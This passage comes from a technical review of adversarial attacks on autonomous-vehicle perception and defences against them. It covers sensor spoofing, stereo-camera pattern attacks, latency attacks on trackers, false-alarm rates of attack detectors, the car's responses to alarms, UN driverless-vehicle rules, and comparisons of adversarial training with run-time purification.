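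The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers added points at controlled distances behind a real car, but their laser and the LiDAR unit were both stationary. By 2021, nobody had fully demonstrated a laser that could follow a moving car accurately enough.

An attacker can also fool both sensors with a single physical object. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), as Hallyburton and colleagues describe it, the attacker optimises the object's shape and texture against a camera model and a LiDAR model together, so neither sensor's data contradicts the other's. The attacker needs the models themselves or close copies of them, which the frustum attack does not require.

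Man and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much each additional compromised sensor helps an attacker who knows about PercepGuard. The simulated attacker could synchronise the attacks perfectly.

| Sensors under attack | Attacks caught | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and the car's speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, LiDAR and speed sensor | 72.7% | 24.8% |

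Falsifying the LiDAR data as well hardly helped the attacker, because the network can estimate an object's relative speed from how quickly its box grows in the image. The car's own speed is harder to infer from the boxes, so the speed sensor adds more information. The sensor is also harder to attack, since the attacker's device has to be within a few centimetres of it. A second source is therefore more useful if it measures something the first cannot and if a single attack cannot reach both.

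Radar measures relative speed directly, so it could supply PercepGuard with this input. Man and colleagues used speeds from the simulator with added noise instead of a real radar, so their results do not show how a radar check would perform under attack.

### Stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses, but the same pattern in the scene can mislead both. To measure distance, the system finds the same detail in both images and calculates

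distance = f × B / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and s the shift of the detail between the two images. With f = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, a shift of 10 pixels means a distance of 8.4 metres. Suppose that the detail belongs to a pattern of stripes that repeats every 4 pixels. Shifts of 6, 10 and 14 pixels then match almost equally well, and these correspond to 14, 8.4 and 6 metres. Choosing the wrong stripe moves the obstacle by several metres.

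The 2026 attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploits this error, which they trace to how stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate images. They tested it on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, two commercial cameras and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the driving experiment, in which the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. It also notes that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error with no attacker present.

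Existing defences failed against the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose one that uses similarity scores from the matching process to detect and suppress false depths. For standard algorithms, it recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing the wrong match. For neural networks, they changed the models themselves. The defence addresses the cause directly, but other groups have yet to test it against attackers who know about it.

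Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found earlier, in *DepthVanish*, that simply repeating an optimised texture worked well in digital images but poorly in physical form. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) instead designed camouflage to match what each lens records, and it also misled stereo models.

An attacker may not need to mislead both lenses of a stereo camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial model and left the other clean, and the combined depth was still wrong. A system that averages or merges two sources without comparing them can pass on an error from just one.

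### Reasoning over several cues

One check may catch an attack that another misses, so some defences combine several. For traffic signs, Man and colleagues point to a method by Gürel and colleagues that tests a sign's shape, colour and text against its label. If stickers make the model report a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the sign's octagonal outline still contradicts the label. The method therefore covers the case that PercepGuard cannot detect from motion.

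*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies several kinds of reasoning to each object to find misclassifications. According to the *PhySense* code page (2024), it combines statistical models with physical rules, and uses pipelining, which overlaps successive stages of processing, to deliver results in time. Besides raising an alarm, it suggests what the object's true label might be, which is more useful to a planner than only a warning that the current label is wrong.

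Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on recorded datasets and in real driving, and report that it resists adaptive attacks. They also drove the same route with and without it, and the two paths differed by less than 3 centimetres on average in each direction. This suggests that PhySense barely disturbs the steering, but the comparison doesn't measure how many attacks it catches. Occlusions slightly reduced PhySense's performance.

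A detector can also check whether an object fits the rest of the scene. A traffic sign is more likely to appear near cars than near a sink, and an existing method, SCEME, uses such relationships within a single frame. When Man and colleagues trained the type of network used in PercepGuard on sequences of SCEME's features, the network caught 98% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%.

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks the parts of an object as well as the tracker's output. Adaptive attacks on VOGUES needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers.

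### Objects never detected, and errors without a contradiction

If stickers hide the stop sign from the moment it comes into range, the tracker never starts a track for it, so there is no motion to test and no break in a track to detect. Man and colleagues state this limit for PercepGuard and similar single-sensor checks. In practice the attack may fail in some frames as the car approaches, but a few scattered detections may not be enough to start a track.

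LiDAR can partly solve this problem. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) reverse Shadow-Catcher's approach by searching the point cloud for empty regions and then locating the obstacles that cause them. They report that this method matches shadows to objects with high accuracy and estimates distance precisely. It could reveal a hidden car, but it would be much less useful for a stop sign, because a panel mounted higher than the LiDAR unit casts no shadow on the ground, and a shadow cannot show what is written on the sign. A map of permanent signs would cover many of these cases, but not temporary signs.

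Other attacks leave the object visible and correctly labelled, and change only its apparent movement. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) disturbs LiDAR perception so that a vehicle's box shifts slightly and the car mispredicts where the vehicle will go. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes (1%). *FlyTrap* (2025) attacks systems that follow a target with a camera. PercepGuard caught most attacks by the basic version but only 2.8% of attacks by another version. The 1% and 2.8% detection rates are below PercepGuard's 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary tracks, so its alarms in those two tests were not evidence of an attack.

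Adversarial training did not fill this gap. Fine-tuning the prediction model on the LiDAR attack lowered the collision rate only from 40% to 35% and raised the model's average error on ordinary traffic from 2.18 to 2.22 metres.

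## Time limits, false alarms and what the car does after an alarm

A run-time defence helps only if it finishes in time for the car to act on the result, and if false alarms are rare enough for its alarms to be worth acting on. The harm a false alarm does depends on how the car responds. Checking another sensor does almost no harm, while an emergency stop on a busy road can cause a crash.

### The time budget

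Researchers often quote 100 milliseconds as the time limit for a self-driving car's perception. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) set this limit so that a car would react faster than the fastest possible human action, which takes 100 to 150 milliseconds. The limit covers everything from the sensor reading to the driving decision, so perception gets only part of it. The car should also make a new decision at least once every 100 milliseconds.

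The figure is a design target, and nobody has shown that 110 milliseconds is dangerous. Lin and colleagues write that the true requirement is largely undefined and cite a human reaction time of 600 milliseconds for drivers who already expect an interruption. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the acceptable delay depends on the car's speed, braking distance, sensors and control software.

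At 40 km/h, a car covers 11.1 metres a second:

| Delay | Distance at 40 km/h | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 0.2 m | A fifth of the 100 ms budget |
| 71 ms | 0.8 m | NutNet on one image |
| 100 ms | 1.1 m | The whole budget |
| 170 ms | 1.9 m | CARLO checking 20 cars in turn |
| 1 s | 11 m | About half the distance needed to brake gently to a stop |

A defence can use only the time that the driving software leaves over. If the limit from image to decision is 100 milliseconds and the software takes 70, a purification step has 30. Even SAC, the fastest of the patch removers timed in APDE, needs 44 milliseconds.

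The average time a defence takes is a poor guide to whether it meets the time limit. Suppose a defence takes 20 milliseconds on most frames but 200 on one frame in a thousand. At 20 frames a second, the car processes 72,000 frames an hour, so the defence exceeds the limit 72 times an hour. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend judging a system by its slowest cases, such as the time within which it processes 99.99% of frames. Even a system that meets the limit on 99.99% of frames can be late on about seven frames an hour.

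The defence also has to keep up with the camera. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds per frame, so it would fall behind unless the car skipped some frames. Two copies running on separate processors could keep up, but each image would still reach the planner 71 milliseconds late. An attack detector that only raises alarms can avoid this delay by running alongside the driving model, but the car may then have started to act on a bad frame before the alarm arrives. This hardly matters if the detector is very fast. *AD²*, for example, reports 0.16 milliseconds per check on a workstation graphics card.

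### False alarms per hour

In a test on driving models described in the next section, an attack detector caught 78% of attacked frames and had a false positive rate of 5%. At 72,000 frames an hour, that rate would produce 3,600 false alarms an hour, or one a second.

The car can wait for several alarms before it reacts. If frames are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.05³ = 0.000125, which gives about 9 an hour. But the chance of catching three attacked frames in a row is 0.78³, or 47%. A looser rule that requires any three alarms in five frames catches more attacks and raises more false alarms, though still fewer than reacting to every alarm.

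| Rule | False alarms per hour | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 3,600 | 78% of single frames |
| Three alarms in five frames | 83 | 93% of five-frame windows |
| Three alarms in a row | 9 | 47% of three-frame windows |

A longer attack gives the detector more chances to catch it. In half a second, or ten frames, the detector would produce three alarms in a row 94% of the time.

In real driving, false alarms cluster just as missed detections do, because a mural that sets off the detector in one frame will probably do so again in the next. If each false alarm is followed by another 80% of the time, the chance of three in a row rises from 0.0125% to 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%. The 3,600 flagged frames then form about 720 runs, of which about 460 are long enough to trigger the rule, so there would be about 460 separate alarms an hour instead of 9.

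For attacked frames, the effect depends on how long the attack lasts. If the detector either always recognises a particular patch or never does, it catches 78% of both three-frame windows and half-second attacks, and waiting longer does not help. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, it would catch 47% of the three-frame windows and 94% of the half-second attacks. A developer therefore has to measure both rates on continuous video, and count separate alarms per hour of driving as well as flagged frames.

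Waiting for consecutive alarms can also miss intermittent attacks. *AD²* describes an attack that blurred one frame in eleven, about twice a second, on a simulated route. The driving score of one end-to-end model, Transfuser, fell from 100 to 36. A rule that needs three alarms in a row would never react to this attack, even if the detector caught every blurred frame.

### How rare attacks are

Suppose a car meets one real attack in 10,000 hours of driving. Nobody knows the true rate, but it is surely low for most cars. At 9 false alarms an hour, the detector raises 90,000 false alarms for each attack, so an alarm is almost certainly false. Even with a much better detector that raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours, ten out of eleven alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector can raise only one false alarm in 10,000 hours, or 720 million frames.

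No test set in this field is large enough to show such a rate. *AD²* reports no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, but a detector with a true FPR of 0.17%, which would wrongly flag about 120 frames an hour, would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. The test also used a single simulated route and the same three kinds of attack as in training.

The base rate of attacks would be much higher when a car is approaching a sign known to have stickers on it, or when nearby cars have just reported attacks, so an alarm deserves more weight in those cases. Otherwise, the car has to respond in a way that does little harm if the alarm is false.

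### Responses to an alarm

The car has six main options, listed here roughly from the least to the most disruptive.

| Response | When it is safe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suspicious region | The region is small and contains nothing the car needs, such as part of a billboard | The region contains a pedestrian, as happened with PAD |
| Rely on another sensor | The sensor can measure what is in doubt, and the attack does not reach it | LiDAR can confirm that a sign is there but not what is written on it |
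| Switch to a defended model | The model is already loaded, runs on time and is accurate enough for the road | The same patch may fool both models |
| Slow down | Traffic behind has room to react | Frequent false alarms cause repeated braking |
| Hand over to a person | A driver is present, alert and has several seconds | The driver takes over too late or misjudges the scene |
| Stop | The car can reach a place out of the traffic | The car stops in a live lane, or on a level crossing |

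Since most alarms are false, the car should start with a response that it can easily reverse. If the detector flags a stop sign 40 metres ahead, the car can check its map and compare the sign's outline with the label without disrupting traffic. If the doubt remains, it can ease off the accelerator. Gentle braking to a stop takes about 21 metres from 40 km/h and 12 metres from 30 km/h, so even slowing down slightly leaves more room for further checks. The car needs to stop only if it can't resolve the doubt before the junction, where the sign would have required a stop anyway.

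A false object ahead leaves less time. If the camera reports a car 15 metres away and the LiDAR finds nothing, the car should brake while it checks. It can safely ignore the object only after a sensor that could have detected a real car has clearly found empty road.

Handing control to a person works best for problems that develop slowly. According to Lin and colleagues, a typical driver takes 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator and 2.2 seconds to reach maximum braking. At 40 km/h, the car covers 24 metres in those 2.2 seconds, and a passenger who has been reading needs longer to react.

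Stopping may not be safe either, because if the attack affects the cameras, the car has to use the same damaged images to find a gap at the roadside. *AD²* suggests a backup controller with actions planned in advance, such as parking, but leaves this to future work. Such a plan cannot allow for a cyclist who appears later, so the backup needs at least one sensor that the attack has not affected.

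Constant caution can also keep a car from finishing its route. Interfuser, the other driving model tested in *AD²*, has a safety controller that restricts its actions, and attacks generally harmed it less than they harmed Transfuser. But without any attack, it completed only 74% of the route because it drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time. It completed the whole route under several of the attacks, and each condition was run only once, so these results give little indication of exactly how much caution reduces route completion.

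### What UN rules require

In June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must run audited safety processes throughout a vehicle's life, carry out credible tests and provide evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They must also monitor and report how the vehicles perform in service, and fit a system that stores driving data.

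The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft's approach as a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence, rather than a single performance threshold. A manufacturer that relies on an attack detector would therefore have to justify the detector's detection rate and false alarms, and the car's response, in that argument. It could use the stored data to count alarms in ordinary traffic and look into their causes.

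The rules also affect the choice of fallback, which is what the car does when it cannot continue normally. They cover vehicles that operate without a fallback user, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT. Such a car has nobody to hand over to, so it has to reach a safe state on its own. The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs reports that drafters were still amending the fallback requirements in the final version of a parallel regulation, UN Regulation No. 185.

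A separate regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, UN R155, requires manufacturers to monitor for, detect and respond to cyberattacks. This requirement fits malware in the image stream well, but it is less clear how far it extends to a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker does not break into any of the car's systems.

### Provoking alarms on purpose

An attacker can block a road without fooling the driving model, by putting up a poster that the attack detector mistakes for an adversarial patch. If every alarm leads to a stop, every car with that detector stops at the poster. This is probably easier than a hiding attack, because the poster only has to look suspicious, and a pattern copied from a published patch may be enough. Gu and colleagues describe the same weakness in systems that check a model's output and refuse to act when they cannot verify it, since an attacker can trigger the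 refusal repeatedly.

The attacker may also set off an alarm deliberately to exploit the car's response. A car that responds by ignoring part of the image could miss a pedestrian standing next to the poster. If it switches models or sensors instead, the attacker could make it use whichever is easier to attack. And if the operator mutes the detector at one junction after a week of false alarms, a real attack there will go unnoticed.

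A response is harder to abuse if it requires a second kind of evidence. The car might stop only if the detector flags a region and the output for that region also contradicts the map, the LiDAR or earlier frames. A suspicious poster in an otherwise consistent scene would then cause at most a brief slowdown. However, the car would ignore some real attacks that produce no contradiction.

### Attacks on processing time

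A latency attack makes the car's software slow instead of wrong. The attacker alters the image so that the detector reports thousands of phantom objects. Many object detectors produce a large number of candidate boxes, then compare them in pairs to remove duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). With 101 candidates there are about 5,000 pairs, and with 19,000 there are 180 million.

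The delay is much smaller than the number of pairs suggests. In one attack that Gu and colleagues review, candidates rose from 101 to about 19,000, but the time per frame rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. Most of the real objects also disappeared from the output. Gu and colleagues also describe a separate evaluation in which Monteuuis and colleagues tested four published attacks on NMS. They found that the attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of the YOLO detector, and concluded that the attacks could not push NMS past a budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds if it ran on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, one YOLO version could still take two seconds.

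Researchers disagree about where the extra time goes. *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models* (Chen, 2025) attributes most of it to minor page faults, brief interruptions in which the operating system maps memory for a program. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that small embedded processors ran short of computing power, while desktop cards lost time moving data to and from the main processor. A developer should therefore profile the actual hardware before trying to fix the bottleneck.

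The tracker is a more promising target. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, exploited the fact that trackers keep a lost object for a number of frames in case it reappears. The attack works in two stages:

1. Phantom boxes appear in one region of the image for long enough that the tracker accepts them as objects. They then move to another region, where the tracker starts new tracks while keeping the old ones.
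2. Before the tracker deletes the old tracks, phantom boxes briefly return to each region and renew them.

The tracker compares every new box with every stored track. If the detector passes on at most 300 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps them for 30 frames, the number of tracks can approach 9,000. The tracker would then make up to 2.7 million comparisons per frame, so a limit on boxes alone does not stop the attack.

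SlowTrack increased the tracking time by a factor of 454 on average, and the time for the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28. Gu and colleagues explain the gap with a simple formula:

overall slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

Here f is the share of normal processing time that the attacked stage uses, and A is how many times slower that stage becomes. The two averages are consistent with a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the time. If the whole pipeline normally takes 50 milliseconds, the tracker has to become about 18 times slower before the total exceeds 100 milliseconds.

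With one common tracker, the attack raised the total to 1,082 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 40 km/h to travel 12 metres. Ma and colleagues then added similar delays to a full driving system in a simulator. The car crashed in 95% of 80 runs, compared with about 30% for earlier latency attacks and none without an attack. These runs don't show that an attacker can cause such a delay on the road. The main attack changed pixels digitally and required full knowledge of the detector, and Ma and colleagues say its effect in the physical world is unclear. Gu and colleagues later reported a smaller delay on an embedded processor, where tracking time rose from 3 to 140 milliseconds.

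*SlowPerception* (2024) used more realistic conditions, projecting the pattern into driving scenes and filming them from the position of a moving car. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 28 metres. Other attacks do not go through the camera. Gu and colleagues describe one that sends altered data to cars that share perception data with each other. On a test vehicle, it pushed processing time past three seconds per frame.

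### Defending the time budget

Adversarial training can reduce the number of phantom objects. Wang and colleagues trained a detector against attacks on its objectness loss, which measures how well the detector separates objects from background, because these attacks produced much the same outputs as latency attacks. They put the noise mainly on the background, where phantoms form most easily, and trained until the hardware could process all the boxes in time. On an embedded processor, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second.

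On driving images, the mAP of the detector YOLOv5s fell from 50.7 to 34.6 on clean images and rose from 5–8 to 25–29 under three latency attacks. The car would run with the lower clean accuracy on every frame to protect against a rare attack. On a collection of everyday photographs, clean mAP fell by only 4.4 points. The speed measurements also come from that collection, so the 43 frames a second may not hold for street scenes.

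Limiting the work takes less computation, provided that the limit comes before the slow step. Capping the boxes that leave NMS does not speed up NMS itself. TrackShield, a defence that Gu and colleagues review, caps the tracks and boxes that enter each comparison and removes tracks that look like phantoms. Against SlowTrack, it cut tracking time from 140 to 6 milliseconds and added only about one millisecond per frame. It did not restore the tracker's accuracy, so the tracks arrive on time but are still unreliable. Strict caps also discard real objects in crowded streets. Gu and colleagues found no defence that had been tested against a latency attack designed to get around it.

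Run-time defences can be slowed down in the same way, because many of them do more work on suspicious inputs. CARLO, for example, runs its slower test only on unclear boxes. If an attacker could make 20 boxes look unclear, the checks would take 2.1 seconds instead of the usual 170 milliseconds. PatchCleanser runs the model many more times when the predictions disagree. A defence that runs only after an alarm has the same weakness, since the attacker can keep the alarm on.

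A fixed time limit prevents the backlog but leaves some objects unchecked. If the car ignores these, an attacker can hide a real vehicle by flooding the defence with decoys. If it accepts them, a fake vehicle can get through and make the car brake. Accepting an unchecked object directly ahead is usually better, because braking for a fake car tends to do less harm than hitting a real one. The defence should also check the nearest objects first, so that any left unchecked are the ones that matter least.

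## The two kinds of defence compared on the same driving models

Most papers test either adversarial training or a run-time defence, each on its own models and attacks, so their results are not directly comparable. Two studies tested both kinds of defence on the same driving models. Every defence they tried left gaps, but flaws in the tests make it hard to say how large those gaps are.

### Three steering models

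In 2020, Deng and colleagues compared defences on three networks that predict a steering angle from a single camera image: DAVE-2 (6 million parameters), Epoch (34 million) and the image classifier VGG16, adapted to output an angle (68 million). All three were trained on 33,805 frames of real driving. The angle runs from −1 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if it moved the prediction by more than 0.3, enough to turn the car clearly the wrong way.

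The attacker was malware that alters camera images before they reach the network. It had five attacks:

- IT-FGSM repeats the fast gradient sign method five times on each image.
- Opt searches for the smallest change that causes a chosen error, in up to 100 steps per image.
- AdvGAN uses a generator network, trained in advance, to produce a pattern for each image in one pass.
- Universal Opt computes a single pattern in advance, which the malware adds to every image.
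- Universal AdvGAN does the same with a generator network.

For adversarial training, Deng and colleagues used one of the attacks to alter images, added those images to the training data and retrained the network. They did this for every attack and every network, producing 15 retrained models. The table shows the results for the Epoch network and the extra load each attack put on the graphics processor.

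| Attack on Epoch | ASR, no defence | ASR after training on the same attack | Added time per image | Added graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2% | 39.3% | 42 ms | 51% |
| Opt | 91.2% | 90.3% | 105 ms | 51% |
| AdvGAN | 100% | 99.8% | 5 ms | 4% |
| Universal Opt | 100% | 100% | none | 0.4% |
| Universal AdvGAN | 99.8% | 99.3% | none | 0.2% |

Adversarial training clearly helped only against IT-FGSM, the weakest attack. The other four attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time against all 15 retrained models. However, the attacks had different limits on how much they could change the image. AdvGAN could change a pixel by up to 0.3, while IT-FGSM took five steps of 0.01, so the high success rates partly reflect much larger changes.

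On clean images, all five retrained versions of DAVE-2, the smallest network, made errors 6 to 10% larger than the original's. Four of the five retrained versions of VGG16, the largest, made errors up to 13% smaller. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training works poorly on small networks, although the extra training images alone could explain VGG16's improvement.

The other proactive defence was defensive distillation, which trains a new network to copy the original's outputs and some of its internal signals. On Epoch, it cut IT-FGSM's success rate to about 10%. It also weakened Opt but did little against the other three attacks. Deng and colleagues explain that distillation smooths the network's gradients, which makes them less useful to an attacker who follows them step by step.

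One of the two reactive defences monitored the graphics processor for unusual activity. IT-FGSM and Opt added noticeable load because the malware computes each change on the car's hardware. The universal patterns added almost no load because the attacker had computed them beforehand, and a sticker on a sign would add none. The study measured the extra load but set no alarm threshold, so it reports no detection rate or false positive rate for monitoring. In a full driving system, a crowded street could also raise the load.

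The other method, feature squeezing, raises an alarm when the steering angles predicted from the original image and a coarser copy differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, it caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged 40% of clean images, or eight false alarms a second at 20 frames a second. With a threshold of 0.05, it caught 78% of attacks and flagged 5% of clean images. However, the paper's introduction gives a false positive rate of up to 40% with the 78% detection rate, so these figures need some caution. Feature squeezing also did worse on VGG16 than on the other two networks.

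Deng and colleagues concluded that developers should use several defences together, but did not test any combination. Their results suggest that some combinations would add little. Adversarial training, distillation and monitoring all worked best against attacks that compute a new change for each image, and none did much against universal patterns. A car with all four defences would still depend almost entirely on feature squeezing to catch a universal pattern.

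### Distance estimates in OpenPilot

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Supercombo, the model in comma.ai's OpenPilot. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system already in use, and a person has to supervise it. Supercombo estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, among other tasks.

The attacks changed only the part of the image that showed this vehicle. They were random noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and CAP-Attack, which updates its pattern from frame to frame as the vehicle moves. Auto-PGD did the most damage, causing the model to overestimate the vehicle's distance by an average of 34.45 metres when it was less than 20 metres away. With that error, a vehicle 15 metres ahead would seem to be about 50 metres ahead, and the car might not brake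 in time.

Chen and colleagues retrained the model on a mixture of 2,400 frames from each of the four attacks. They also tested several purification methods: DiffPIR, which uses a diffusion model to repair the image, and some simple filters. The table gives the average error in metres, which is negative when vehicles seemed closer than they were.

| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Random noise, 0–20 m | Random noise, 60–80 m | Added time per image |
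|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.30 | 0.14 | none |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 | 1.47 | 0.25 | −43.04 | none |
| Diffusion repair | 4.98 | −3.77 | −1.06 | −5.27 | 1–2 s |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 | −21.25 | 4.51 | −24.18 | about 20 ms |
| Median filter | 25.57 | 2.20 | −0.02 | −1.89 | about 20 ms |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.87 | 0.94 | 1.66 | −2.57 | about 20 ms |

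Adversarial training and diffusion repair reduced the close-range error under Auto-PGD by about the same amount. Adversarial training did better against the two other optimised attacks. Its errors were 4.17 metres under FGSM and 4.89 metres under CAP-Attack, compared with 6.60 and 8.42 metres for diffusion repair. Diffusion repair is also far too slow, because a car at 40 km/h travels 11 to 22 metres while DiffPIR repairs one image.

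With an error of −43.04 metres, a vehicle 70 metres ahead would seem to be only 27 metres away, which could trigger needless braking. Chen and colleagues take the error as a sign that training against close-range attacks harms long-range estimates. But the same model's error at that range was between 0.16 and 1.47 metres under the other three attacks. The extreme value appeared only under the weakest attack, so it could also come from a fault in one test or a mistake in the table.

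The study does not report the retrained model's errors on clean images. The random-noise columns are the closest substitute, since noise barely affected the undefended model. By this measure, diffusion repair made vehicles seem about 1 metre too close at short range and 5 metres too close at long range.

A filter that applied random resizing, padding or noise left a close-range error of 4.5 to 5 metres under every attack, including one that was only random noise. The filter seems to have destroyed the attacks but added an error of its own. Nearby vehicles seemed farther away and distant ones much closer, perhaps because resizing changes a vehicle's apparent size. Deng and colleagues had similarly left out random rotation because it causes large errors in a predicted steering angle, even though it may not affect an object's label.

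All these figures average positive and negative errors together, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. A defence would score zero if the model's estimates of the vehicle's distance were 10 metres too high in half of the frames and 10 metres too low in the other half. Differences of a metre or so, such as the one between adversarial training and diffusion repair under Auto-PGD, therefore can't be used to rank the defences.

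### Stop signs in YOLOv8

For the second task, Chen and colleagues trained the YOLOv8 detector to find only stop signs. They used RP₂, the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues, instead of CAP-Attack. The table shows the detector's recall in percent.

| Defence | Random noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP₂ stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 61.0 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| Mixed adversarial training | 96.7 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 89.0 |
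| Diffusion repair | 98.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 90.0 |
| Median filter | 89.9 | 75.0 | 94.8 | 83.6 |

Adversarial training and diffusion repair again gave similar results. The median filter helped against faint changes to the whole image but not against stickers.

The mAP scores for the mixed model are hard to trust. Under Auto-PGD, the model found 97.64% of the signs, and 99.09% of its boxes were correct. By the usual calculation, this implies an mAP of at least 96.7, but the paper reports 87.9, which is lower than the 95.1 without a defence. A reader who looked only at mAP would conclude that the training did harm, although precision and recall both improved.

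Training on a single attack could make the detector more vulnerable to others. The detector trained only on RP₂ stickers had an mAP of 40.8 under FGSM, compared with 72.7 for the undefended detector. Training on FGSM or Auto-PGD alone gave more even results across attacks.

Chen and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar internal signals for altered copies of the same image. This adds no processing time while the car is driving, but it raised mAP under FGSM only to between 75.7 and 79.7.

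The undefended detector found far more signs under Auto-PGD than under random noise, even though Auto-PGD searches for the most harmful change. Either the noise was much stronger or Auto-PGD was poorly tuned for this task. In either case, high recall under this version of Auto-PGD is weak evidence of a good defence.

### Problems with both tests

| | Deng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
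| Adversarial training | Retraining on a fixed set of images from one attack | Retraining on a fixed set from one attack or all four |
| New attacks made against the retrained model | Not stated, but likely | No |
| Attacker who adapts to the run-time defences | No | No |
| Clean images tested after adversarial training | Yes | No |
| Closed-loop test | No | No |

Neither study used full min-max training. Chen and colleagues quote the formula but trained on attacked images they had made beforehand. A network can learn to handle a fixed set of attacked images and still fail on new ones, as Bayer and colleagues found with patches. The poor results from 2020 therefore show only that this simple version of adversarial training fails on steering models.

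A fair test also has to make new attack patterns for the retrained network. Deng and colleagues do not say whether they did this, but their results suggest that they did. When they reused patterns made for one network against another, only about 4% succeeded on average. Old patterns would probably have lost some of their effect on a retrained network too, yet most attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is not conclusive, because a retrained network resembles its original more closely than it resembles a different design, so old patterns may work better on it.

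Chen and colleagues tested the retrained models on ready-made attacked images, which can overstate how much protection retraining gives. A distance model trained only on random noise had an error of 7.43 metres under Auto-PGD at close range, less than half the 16.83 metres of a model trained on FGSM. Random noise contains no information about how an attacker would exploit the network, so training on it should give little protection against Auto-PGD. It is more likely that the images targeted the original weights and lost much of their effect once any retraining had changed them. If so, a new attack on the mixed model could cause an error well above 5.84 metres.

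The run-time defences also had an easy test, because none of the attacks was designed to evade them. Deng and colleagues considered an attack designed to evade feature squeezing but left it out as too slow to run while the car drives, since it took 20 to 30 seconds per image even on small images of handwritten digits. But an attacker could spend days preparing a universal pattern that produces the same wrong angle on both the original image and the coarser copy, and the malware would then add it to each frame almost instantly.

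Chen and colleagues likewise made their attacks without accounting for the filters or the diffusion model. The attacks tested in *AD²* also didn't account for the defence.

### What each kind costs

Of the two studies, only Chen and colleagues reported how much time the defences add while driving. Adversarial training added none, while purification took about 20 milliseconds to 2 seconds per image. Accuracy, training effort and upkeep are harder to compare, and other studies give better evidence on some of them.

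Most of the computing time in adversarial training goes into making the attacks. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) needed 49.4 hours on one graphics card to make a single patch against a YOLOv5 detector. At that rate, 25 patches would take more than seven weeks. Their faster method, which works from small random samples of the images, made 25 patches in 112.6 hours, or 4.5 hours each. These patches were slightly weaker, with an average attack success rate of 60.0% compared with 66.9% for the single patch. Lee and colleagues argue that variety matters more than strength for training, because patches made in the usual way tend to exploit the same weaknesses and leave the detector's other weaknesses uncorrected. They consider it impractical to make a new patch at every training step, but Li and colleagues avoided most of that computation by updating the patch and the detector together.

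*LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for object detectors usually depends on a particular attack goal, size limit and loss, so the protection may not carry over to new attacks or to a different detector design. The developer may therefore have to repeat the training and recheck all the driving model's ordinary behaviour each time a new kind of patch appears or the developer replaces the model.

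A run-time defence is easier to update without changing the driving model. For example, the developer can retrain a patch finder on new patches, which helped considerably in tests by Zheng and colleagues. But a defence that compares a model's outputs, such as feature squeezing, needs a new threshold when the model changes. A new camera could also change how often any of these defences raises false alarms.

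In the table below, "weak evidence" marks cells based mainly on reasoning or on tests with attackers who did not know about the defence.

| Cost | Adversarial training | Run-time detection and purification |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Object detectors ranged from a gain of 6 points of AP to a loss of 24 points of mAP, depending on the training and test images. The loss in *AdROD* was 2.3 points. | A detector that only raises alarms leaves the model's output unchanged. Patch removers cost up to 6 points in the tests by Zheng and colleagues and up to 9 in *AdROD*. |
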